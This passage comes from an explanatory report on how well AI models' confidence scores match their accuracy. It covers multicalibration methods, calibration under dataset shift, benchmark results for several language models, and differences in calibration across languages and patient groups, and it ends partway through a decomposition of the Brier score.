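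For the invented assistant, the three-step algorithm produced scores within 4 points of the observed frequency for all four combinations of difficulty and language. Under any mix of those four kinds of question, the average score can therefore be wrong by at most 4 points, while the original score of 80% could be wrong by as much as 24. But neither guarantee covers a population that differs in some unrecorded way, such as one that asks mostly about medicine. Multicalibration also doesn't help if the correct answers change, because covariate shift assumes that they stay the same. Nor can it provide evidence about questions missing from the developer's data. Because the texts in Afrin and Shihab's tasks had so little in common, a developer who fitted a multicalibrated score on one task would have had little basis for using it on another.

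### Multicalibration in use

A well-trained model may need little further correction. Each step of the algorithm lowers the Brier score, so a model that no step can improve is already multicalibrated. Hansen and colleagues found in 2024 that multicalibrating models after training had limited effect on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census records), according to *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025).

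Later results from Meta are more favourable. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, give three reasons why companies had made little use of multicalibration: engineers had to list the groups themselves, the algorithms were too slow, and the algorithms could make a model's predictions worse. MCGrad needs only a list of features. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees added together, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the current score as well as the features, so they can find the kinds of cases for which a particular score is wrong. MCGrad repeats this in rounds until its predictions on held-out data stop improving. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores.

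Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public tabular datasets. They measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any of many groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. On a short list of groups that the older algorithm was given in advance, MCGrad reduced the measure by 54% and the older algorithm reduced it by 36%. MCGrad's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hansen and colleagues', because the models it corrected here were logistic regressions, which leave more errors to find than a flexible model would.

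That doubt applies less to the results from Meta's own products. Hundreds of models at Meta use MCGrad, and it makes over a million predictions a second. In 27 live experiments, Tax and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling on models that already used boosted trees, and MCGrad did significantly better in 24. They evaluated each model on a measure chosen for its product, so the results show that MCGrad is useful but not how much of the benefit came from calibration. MCGrad can also use features to improve the ranking of cases, which Platt scaling can't.

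A separate test on 120 models did measure calibration. ECE fell for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction, but in the worst tenth ECE rose by at least 8%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models with poor results and traced most of the problems to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. In some cases the two sets clearly came from different populations, and multicalibration did not protect the models from that mistake.

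Applying the method to a chatbot also requires labels, and a developer rarely learns which of its answers to users were right. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to manage with less. One of their methods uses a sample of positive cases and a sample of unlabelled ones. For the invented assistant, suppose that the developer knows that 70% of all answers are right and has a random sample of the right ones. Easy questions make up 43% of that sample and 33% of all questions. The frequency of right answers to easy questions is then

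0.70 × 0.43 / 0.33 ≈ 90%,

although nobody has identified a single wrong answer. The method needs the overall figure of 70% from somewhere else, and it fails if users are more likely to confirm right answers to some kinds of question than others. In Futami and Ishida's experiments, estimates from such incomplete labels could closely follow those from full labels, and corrections based on them could improve calibration.

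Language models have the kind of error that multicalibration is designed to correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The invented assistant's single score of 80% had the same fault. Researchers have started to develop multicalibrated scores for language models, as in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026). *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* covers related models that learn from protein sequences instead of text and predict which mutations cause disease. It reports that calibrating these models within subgroups of mutations made their probabilities more reliable and improved their ability to tell harmful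 mutations from harmless ones.

Researchers can define the subgroups of proteins by measurable properties, but a question to a chatbot is just text. The developer has to decide whether to work out and record its difficulty, its topic or the user's first language before any algorithm can check the scores against them.

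## How far calibration moves between benchmarks, tasks and settings

The choice of population matters in practice only if calibration changes noticeably from one population to another. If an assistant's answers with a score of 80% were right about 80% of the time wherever people used it, a developer could calibrate it on any convenient set of cases. Researchers measured such changes in calibration first for image classifiers and more recently for language models.

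### Distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set. These versions covered 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. This is a covariate shift, since distorting a picture doesn't change its correct label. Accuracy fell as the distortion increased, so the classifiers' confidence scores had to fall equally far for them to stay calibrated.

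They usually didn't. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the distorted test sets, in percentage points. A quarter of the sets had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
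| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on undistorted pictures. It worked well on similar pictures and on mildly distorted ones, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points, stayed better calibrated. Five networks were enough for most of the improvement. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

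Recalibration also made calibration worse in another experiment, where models predicted clicks on online advertisements. The researchers simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the recorded categories with random ones. Temperature scaling fitted on the original data raised the median ECE from 9.7 points to 11.3. Ensembles had better Brier scores than the unadjusted model, but their median ECE was no lower, at 10.0. In a third experiment, networks trained to read handwritten digits mostly gave confident answers about pictures from a different collection, for which every available answer was wrong.

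These experiments don't show how far calibration moves in ordinary use, because the experimenters decided how badly to distort the pictures. With milder distortions, the same classifiers would have looked much better calibrated.

### New scanners, hospitals and places

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise without anyone distorting the data. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from the original source and from different ones. For example, they trained models to assess breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on images from five others. They trained models to grade diabetic eye disease on American images and tested them on French and Indian ones. The equipment ranged from high-quality scanners to phone cameras, and the disease was more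 common in some collections than in others. Other models classified tissue samples from hospitals with different staining methods, or animals in places missing from the training data.

Roschewitz and colleagues present their calibration errors in charts and focus on comparing methods, so they don't give a single figure for how much calibration worsened under shift. The amount also depended heavily on how they trained the model. On two of the tasks, before any recalibration, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities gave an ECE under shift 50% lower than standard training did.

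Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method tested. An experiment with models of different sizes indicated that the benefit came from this earlier training rather than the foundation models' size. Ensembles helped too, as they had in the 2019 experiments.

Another method that worked for single models was to add photographs of textures to the labelled images used to fit the recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures were unrelated to the task, so the researchers gave each one a label that made every class equally likely. With these extra images, simple temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for dataset shift.

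The textures probably help because they push the fitted temperature up, which lowers confidence on all images. This improves calibration where the model was overconfident, as models often are on unfamiliar images, but it can make the model underconfident on the original ones. The researchers found such a trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where methods that were better calibrated under shift tended to be worse calibrated on the original source.

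Lowering the invented assistant's score from 80% to 75% would raise its calibration error on the benchmark from zero to 5 points and reduce it among users from 10 points to 5. A developer who lowers scores as a precaution has already given the user population some weight, even without any labelled cases from it.

Ensembles involved a similar trade-off, since calibrating each network before averaging worked better under shift, while calibrating the average worked better on the original source. Adding textures often made ensembles worse on both. Some changes, however, improved calibration both on the original images and under shift, and the best results in both settings came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models whose members were calibrated individually.

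### Language models on six sets of questions

For language models, the most detailed comparison comes from Michael and colleagues, who published their plan of analysis before collecting the data. They tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, and asked each for its confidence on six sets of questions:

- SAT-EN, questions about reading passages from an American college entrance exam
- SciQ, multiple-choice science questions
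- BoolQ, true-or-false general knowledge questions
- LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from an American law school entrance exam
- HaluEval, in which the model rates answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them deliberately false
- LifeEval, which asks for predictions of how long people will live

The table gives average stated confidence, then accuracy, for four of the models. For HaluEval, accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were true.

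| Question set | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | 83%, 99% | 79%, 93% | 76%, 98% | 93%, 99% |
| SciQ | 92%, 97% | 92%, 97% | 83%, 98% | 95%, 98% |
| BoolQ | 92%, 84% | 93%, 85% | 83%, 86% | 99%, 85% |
| LSAT-AR | 71%, 45% | 86%, 36% | 82%, 97% | 98%, 97% |
| HaluEval | 96%, 52% | 76%, 52% | 54%, 52% | 60%, 52% |
| LifeEval | 50%, 54% | 60%, 55% | 54%, 54% | 53%, 54% |

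Across all the questions, the 11 models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9 points. But it was 25 points too high on the logic puzzles and 12 points too low on the reading passages, so the overall gap depends on how many questions each set contributes. If the six sets counted equally, the gap would be 7 points. On SciQ and SAT-EN alone, the models were underconfident by about 9 points.

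The logic puzzles also show that a test set's difficulty depends on the system being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-o3 stated similar confidence, but GPT-4o solved 36% of the puzzles and was overconfident by 50 points, while GPT-o3 solved 97% and was underconfident by 15. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed those that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, which is far too small to explain the difference. As models improve, they may become underconfident on benchmarks where earlier models were overconfident.

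### The effect of difficulty

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. The wording of the question makes it obvious that a guess is much less likely to be within one year of the truth than within 20.

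For the one-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year questions, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence moved in the right direction, but it rose by only 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. A straight line through these two results gives

stated confidence ≈ 34.2 + 0.56 × (accuracy − 9.6),

with both quantities in per cent. The two are equal when accuracy is about 66%. On this line, a test with enough hard questions to bring accuracy down to 40% would find the models overconfident by 11 points. One with enough easy questions to bring it up to 90% would find them underconfident by 11 points. As in the invented example, only the mix of questions would differ.

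Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. A change in difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only as far as the person or model detects the change. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, and is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

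On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty, much like the invented assistant's single score. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. This measure is about 0 if confidence falls in step with the best achievable accuracy and about 1 if it doesn't fall. Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%, had a value of 0.996. GPT-4o had 0.60, Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.33 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05. The average was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.73 for the other six.

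The effect of difficulty is thus large but not inevitable. Some of the reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and were probably in their training data. About 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers clearly used specific values from the tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of having memorised them, and its value was still only 0.18. The hard-easy effect also remained among answers without such signs.

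The mix of easy and hard questions matters less for a model with a low value on this measure, just as it would for the invented assistant with a separate score for each kind. But difficulty is unusually easy to detect in LifeEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly calibrated on average on LifeEval, yet its average confidence on BoolQ was 14 points too high.

### Difficulty that is hard to detect

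The 200 questions in ConfidenceBench separate some of the ways in which a question can be difficult. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts. An unknowable question might ask for the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. All the questions have four options. The researchers ran each of the 15 models three times, with these average results for six of them:

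| Model | Accuracy | ECE, percentage points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Difficulty does not always produce overconfidence, or the unknowable questions would have produced the most. They are easy to recognise as guesses, and models tended to give them a confidence of 25%, the chance of picking the right option at random. Models often did better than that, perhaps because some wrong options were easy to rule out. A request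 for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel looks more like an ordinary question about a famous book, and it seems easier to be confidently wrong about it.

In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, the models' difficulty ratings identified the very hardest problems but hardly tracked how often the models succeeded on the rest. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy. A model could therefore be well calibrated on obviously impossible questions and ordinary easy ones but badly overconfident on questions that only look easy.

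Other ratings, such as effort, may reflect difficulty better than confidence does. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 standard and hard tasks in eight fields. After each answer, the models rated their confidence and the effort the task had required, among other things. On standard tasks, larger models had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. On hard tasks, even large models' confidence was much further from accuracy than an estimate based on their effort ratings. Six of the main models answered between 27% and 52% of the hard questions correctly. The models' ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably on tasks that required recalling facts than on those that required several steps of reasoning.

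Which of two models is better calibrated can depend on the questions, so a buyer would need to know what kind of question the model will be used for. On the LSAT puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 33 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1. Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated on BoolQ, with 8 points against 15, and on ConfidenceBench, with 17 against 20. The two studies used different prompts and settings, which may explain some of the differences between their results, but the order of the models also reverses within Michael and colleagues' results.

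### The same questions in a different setting

Calibration can change even when the questions stay the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared how base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions trained to follow instructions rated answers to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. It also varied whether an answer appeared in the chat as the assistant's or as part of the user's message. In some cases, moving the answer to the user's message restored the instruction-trained models' calibration to the base models' level or better.

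This may help to explain the results on HaluEval, where the instructions told each model that it had written the answer it was rating. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% of them were true. A developer who presents answers one way when measuring calibration and another way in deployment could therefore get misleading results even from representative questions.

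Some settings affect calibration less. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, its ECE stayed between 6.7 and 7.8 points, a range no larger than the variation between runs at a single level.

### Benchmarks and users' questions

These studies compare test sets with one another. None measured the gap in the invented example, between a model's calibration on a benchmark and its calibration on its users' questions, and no published study of a language model appears to have done so.

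The nearest substitute is a benchmark built from real conversations. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) used conversations to create a set of questions about software development and asked models to state their confidence in their answers. Answers with higher confidence were right more often, but every model was overconfident. The questions were realistic, but they may have differed from the ones developers originally asked. A benchmark needs questions with checkable answers, while people also ask for advice, explanations and code that can be partly right.

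The same difficulty helps to explain why the direct comparison is missing. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, existing calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each answer. Benchmarks supply the correct answers. For open-ended text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think researchers still have to work out how to define both confidence and correctness. Someone would also have to label a representative sample of users' conversations, many of which are private.

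Because calibration varies so much between test sets, it could also differ widely between a benchmark and the questions users ask. The 10-point change in the invented example is smaller than the spread for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ECE ranged from 1 to 20 points across the two studies. But the direction of the difference is hard to predict. Benchmark designers have a reason to prefer hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. If users mostly ask easier questions, a model that is overconfident on a leaderboard could be well calibrated or even underconfident in use. But it could be more overconfident in use if people turn to it mainly when they are stuck, or ask questions that are harder than they look.

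## How calibration differs between groups of people

The invented assistant answered 75% of first-language users' questions correctly and 60% of other users'. Both groups ask the questions, whereas in Hu's example an algorithm assesses Emily and Jamal, who may never see their scores.

People can ask a language model questions or be the subject of them. If a patient asks about a symptom, the question reflects the patient's language, dialect and spelling. If a doctor asks about the patient, the question is in the doctor's words, and the patient's group appears only as part of the description. A model could be well calibrated for questions from a group and badly calibrated for questions about it, so evidence of calibration for one kind of question doesn't establish it for the other.

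### The person asked about

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 questions about adult patients from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence to each, stating the patient's sexual orientation ("The patient identifies as homosexual"), religion, or both. These details were meant to have no bearing on the answer. The researchers compared how nine models performed with and without the sentence.

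They calculated confidence from agreement among ten sampled answers. If p_k is the share of the ten that chose option k out of four, then

confidence = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Ten identical answers give 100%, a nine-to-one split gives 77%, and an even split between two options gives 50%. This formula measures agreement but doesn't guarantee that answers with 77% confidence will be right 77% of the time. Some of the calibration error therefore comes from the formula, with or without the added sentence.

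The table shows results for four of the models. Changes in accuracy and ECE are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to its original value.

| Model | Accuracy | Change, "heterosexual" | Change, "homosexual" | Brier score | Change, "homosexual" | ECE | Change, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.65 | −7.21 | 0.10 | +32% | 5.0 | +1.87 |
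| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.74 | −2.92 | 0.08 | +29% | 4.9 | +1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.40 | −3.05 | 0.12 | +11% | 9.8 | +1.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.80 | −1.35 | 0.07 | +6% | 5.5 | +0.01 |

Testoni and Calixto call this a "calibration crisis", relying mainly on the Brier score. The ECE figures in their appendix support a milder conclusion. A 6% rise from 0.07 is only about 0.004, and GPT-5.1's ECE hardly moved. Even OpenBioLLM-70B's ECE rose only from 5.0 points to 6.9. On the original questions, the nine models' ECEs ranged from 4.9 to 25.8 points, and no added sentence raised any model's ECE by more than 3.8, so a hospital's choice of model would affect calibration much more than the added sentence would.

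ECE changed less than accuracy partly because confidence usually fell too. OpenBioLLM-70B's average confidence fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.1's by 1.3. OpenBioLLM-70B's Brier score rose so much partly because its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87). GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence fell by only 0.1, so a doctor could not have noticed the drop in accuracy from the confidence score.

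The size of the effect also depends on the wording. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 2.65 points even with "heterosexual", so part of the loss came from adding a sentence of this kind at all. When the researchers put "who identifies as homosexual" into the opening description instead, the model lost 3.5 points, about half as much as before. With "gay" in place of "homosexual", it lost 6.4. Testoni and Calixto also stress that combining sexual orientation with religion often did more harm than either alone. This held for some models, but OpenBioLLM-70B lost less with every combination than with "homosexual" alone.

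Accuracy also fell when GPT-5.1 answered in its own words instead of choosing from multiple options, by 3.8 points when the patient was described as "homosexual" and 0.6 points when described as "heterosexual". In one case, it changed a correct diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease to kidney disease caused by HIV, although nothing in the description suggested HIV, and its confidence stayed high. This example shows that a medically irrelevant detail can lead to a confident mistake, but not how often stereotypes cause the errors. The study used exam questions rather than real medical records and did not test models that reason before answering.

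*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) reports ECE separately for male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 5 points for male pronouns and 16 for female pronouns on one set of sentences, but 26 for male and 12 for female on another. The study counts a prediction as correct if it matches human annotators' judgement of which pronoun fits the stereotype, so these figures measure how closely a model's confidence follows human stereotypes, not whether its answers are more reliable for men or for women.

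A model's calibration can also depend on the group that a prompt tells it to speak as. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models, including GPT-4o, to answer as an expert, as a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models stated more confidence as experts than as laymen, although their accuracy was similar. Differences in confidence between the demographic roles also followed stereotypes. A company that gives its chatbot a character could therefore change the chatbot's calibration without changing its answers.

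### The language of the question

The most extensive evidence about people who ask questions concerns language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families on human-translated multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMMLU, which covers 15 languages, and Belebele, which covers 122. Each benchmark has the same questions in every language, so differences between languages can't come from a different mix of topics. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option it chooses.

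The table gives ECE on MMMLU in percentage points.

| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

The gap ranges from 18.5 points for LLaMA3 to almost nothing for Qwen3, and it is slightly reversed for Olmo3, which is badly calibrated in English too. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and Qwen2.5's covered 29, which suggests that wider coverage helps, though Qwen3 also had twice as much data. All the models are fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

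The direction of the calibration error differs between models. LLaMA3 was underconfident in languages other than English, while Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. Lowering the scores for everyone who doesn't write in English would improve Aya's calibration and worsen LLaMA3's.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model answers a group's questions accurately. LLaMA3's ECE was 8 points in Yoruba and 14 in French, but it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, compared with 51% of the French ones. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. The model was better calibrated in Yoruba because its accuracy and its confidence scores were both low.

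The gap also appears outside multiple-choice questions. When LLaMA3 stated its confidence in free-text answers to general knowledge questions, its ECE was 27 points in English and averaged 41 in other languages. On mathematics problems, the figures were 13 and 24.

### How far corrections close the language gap

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and developers normally take its probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the probability that each earlier layer gave to the model's final answer. Calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. The researchers suggest that training mainly in English makes the last layer's probabilities a poor measure of confidence in other languages.

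Their method, LACE, uses labelled questions in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, and averages their probabilities. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's average ECE was 22.4 points without either method, 6.0 with LACE, and 3.1 with LACE and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling with one temperature for all languages increased ECE from 22.4 points to 23.4, because different languages needed different corrections. For Aya, which was overconfident in every language, isotonic regression alone reduced ECE from 24.4 points to 9.2, and combining it with LACE reduced ECE to 3.5.

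LACE adjusts each language separately while the ordinary corrections treat all languages alike, so some of its advantage may come from the separate adjustment rather than from the earlier layers. The improvement also looks smaller on the Brier score, which for LLaMA3 fell only from 0.230 to 0.205. Better calibration did not raise the model's accuracy, and it only moderately improved how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

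The correction worsened calibration for English speakers in tests with free-text answers. On mathematics problems, LACE cut LLaMA3's average ECE in other languages from 38.4 points to 19.3, but raised it in English from 14.8 to 18.1. It also raised ECE in English by 2.7 points on general knowledge questions. In principle, a method that chooses layers for each language could leave English calibration unchanged. Chance patterns in the labelled questions may have led LACE to choose the wrong layers.

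### Calibration without equal usefulness

Some systems are no worse calibrated in less common languages. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories and gives a probability for its choice. They asked it to identify sentiment or emotion in the same sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia. Its ECE was 3.6 points lower in the regional languages on one dataset and 2.0 points lower on another, with no clear difference on a third. The researchers had predicted that it would be higher.

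Jev was still less accurate in many of these languages. In Buginese, giving it the Indonesian version of each sentence raised its accuracy by 37 points. Its ECE didn't rise because its confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy did. But on all three datasets, its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the regional languages. A score can therefore be equally well calibrated for two groups and still be less useful to one of them. If a company had people check every answer below a certain score, they would catch fewer errors in those languages for the same amount of work.

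Even the direction of the error varies between studies. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o worded an answer with strong certainty, the answer was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a Llama model that judged how easy texts were to read was right more often in French than in English (95% against 89%) but stated less confidence in French.

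### What people ask and how they write

Translated questions isolate the effect of language, but people who speak different languages also ask about different things. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages about local history, customs and culture. The models were severely overconfident. GPT-5.2, the best calibrated, had an ECE of 34 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, had 39. Part of this overconfidence probably comes from how the benchmark was built, since the writers tested their questions on models and could revise or replace any that were too easy.

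Chen and colleagues report calibration only for all the languages combined, so their results don't show which speakers get the least reliable scores. Accuracy varied a lot between languages. On a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones and too many refusals, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80 out of 100 in French and 53 in Japanese. But the Japanese questions were harder, like those from later-language users in the invented example.

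Evidence on dialect mostly concerns accuracy rather than calibration. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answered fewer questions correctly, on average, when the same questions were written in other varieties of English, such as Singaporean or African American English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for African American English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that three leading models of the time gave worse answers to users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States.

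We can't infer calibration from these results, because confidence could fall along with accuracy, as Jev's did in Indonesia, or stay almost unchanged, as GPT-4.1-mini's did when a patient was homosexual. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured calibration on a dialect task, in which Jev identified features of Indian English. Jev's ECE was 6 points, compared with a median of 16 on other short-text tasks. But this compares different tasks, not the same task in two dialects, so it can't show how a speaker's dialect affects calibration.

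No published study appears to have measured whether confidence scores are equally well calibrated for experts and beginners. Any difference would matter because beginners are less likely to notice when a confident answer is wrong. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) classified 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and judged that the user had less expertise than the model in 80% of them.

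### Groups that nobody named

All these studies start with a group that someone thought to examine. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for badly calibrated kinds of question without a list of groups. For each question, their method calculates

residual = outcome − score,

where the outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. At a score of 80%, a right answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. The average over many similar questions estimates how far the score is from the true frequency.

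Deciding which questions count as similar is difficult. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a neural network to place each question at a point in an abstract space. They then average the residuals around each point, giving nearby questions more weight. Training moves the points to make the squares of these local averages as large as possible.

The invented benchmark shows why this works. If easy and hard questions are mixed together, their errors cancel and every local average is close to zero. If the network separates them, the averages are +0.1 for easy questions and −0.2 for hard ones, and the average square is

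(2/3 × 0.1²) + (1/3 × 0.2²) = 0.02.

The network would therefore learn to separate easy questions from hard ones even though nobody had labelled them. It could also satisfy its objective trivially by isolating every question, since a single residual is always large. To prevent this, the method penalises points with too few neighbours. The researchers then check the regions it finds on questions held out from training.

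They applied the method to 12 models on four datasets covering medical exams, general knowledge and people's preferences between two replies. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 points higher than on the dataset as a whole. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, larger models had more uneven calibration than smaller ones.

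The researchers also used the local averages to correct the scores. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where it had been good, because they make the same correction to all questions with the same score. The local correction improved calibration in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without worsening it where it had been good.

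The models were base models, not assistants, so the regions in a commercial chatbot may differ. The regions are also groups of questions, not of people. A region might consist mostly of questions from people who write in a second language, or it might be unrelated to who is asking. The method doesn't show why a region is badly calibrated. Finding out whether a region corresponds to a group of people would require information about the users.

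### Whether the score should follow the group

People can accept these measurements and still disagree about which population a confidence score should be calibrated for. They disagree about whether a model's accuracy for a group is the right confidence for one of its members. Suppose a hospital uses OpenBioLLM-70B, and the model is 77% accurate for most patients and 70% accurate for those whose records say they are homosexual. If two patients have the same symptoms but only one has a record that says he is homosexual, people could disagree about whether 70% is the right confidence for him.

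The sentence is irrelevant to the diagnosis but relevant to whether the model gets it right, so by Salmon's test it belongs in the definition of the class. In the narrowest class with reliable data, this patient's answer gets a score of 70%. A single score calibrated for the whole hospital would be nearly 77% for both patients. If 5% of records contained the sentence, the model's lower accuracy on them would reduce the overall figure by less than 0.4 points. A multicalibrated score would be close to 70% for this patient and 77% for the other, but only if the developer had included sexual orientation among the groups to check.

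A sceptic would say that neither figure is an individual patient's probability, because the sentence probably changes the model's answer in only some cases. 70% may be too low for a patient whose diagnosis the sentence doesn't affect, and it is far too high for one whose diagnosis the sentence makes wrong.

There is also a moral objection to giving these two patients different scores, since they differ only in a trait unrelated to their illness. If doctors review every answer with a score below 75%, they will review only one of the two cases. The extra review might protect that patient or just make him wait longer. Testoni and Calixto warn that unreliable confidence scores could lead to this kind of unequal treatment. But giving both patients 77% would hide from doctors that the model is less accurate for one patient's group. As long as accuracy differs between the groups, the same score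 can't be calibrated for both.

Testoni and Calixto would rather change the model so that neither its answers nor its confidence depends on irrelevant details. If this brought accuracy to 77% for both groups, equal confidence scores could also be calibrated. They don't think deleting the trait from the record is enough, because the trait sometimes matters medically and a model can often infer it from other details.

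This remedy is much harder to apply to language. The language of a mathematics problem is as irrelevant to its solution as the patient's sexual orientation is to his diagnosis, but developers are far from making models equally accurate in every language. LLaMA3 answered 61% of the MMMLU questions correctly in English and 27% in Yoruba. Giving Yoruba speakers the English confidence score would only appear to treat them equally, and would encourage them to rely on answers that are usually wrong.

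## What recalibrating to one population repairs and what it leaves

Suppose a developer adjusted LLaMA3's confidence scores in Yoruba to match the model's 27% accuracy on questions in that language. Yoruba speakers would know how often to expect a right answer, but they might still be unable to tell which answers were right. The Brier score reflects both poor calibration and failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and we can separate the two.

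### The two parts of the Brier score

Group the answers by their scores. Let μ_k be the share of answers with the score q_k, f_k the fraction of them that are right, and f̄ the fraction of all answers that are right. Averaging the formula from the expected-loss argument over these groups gives

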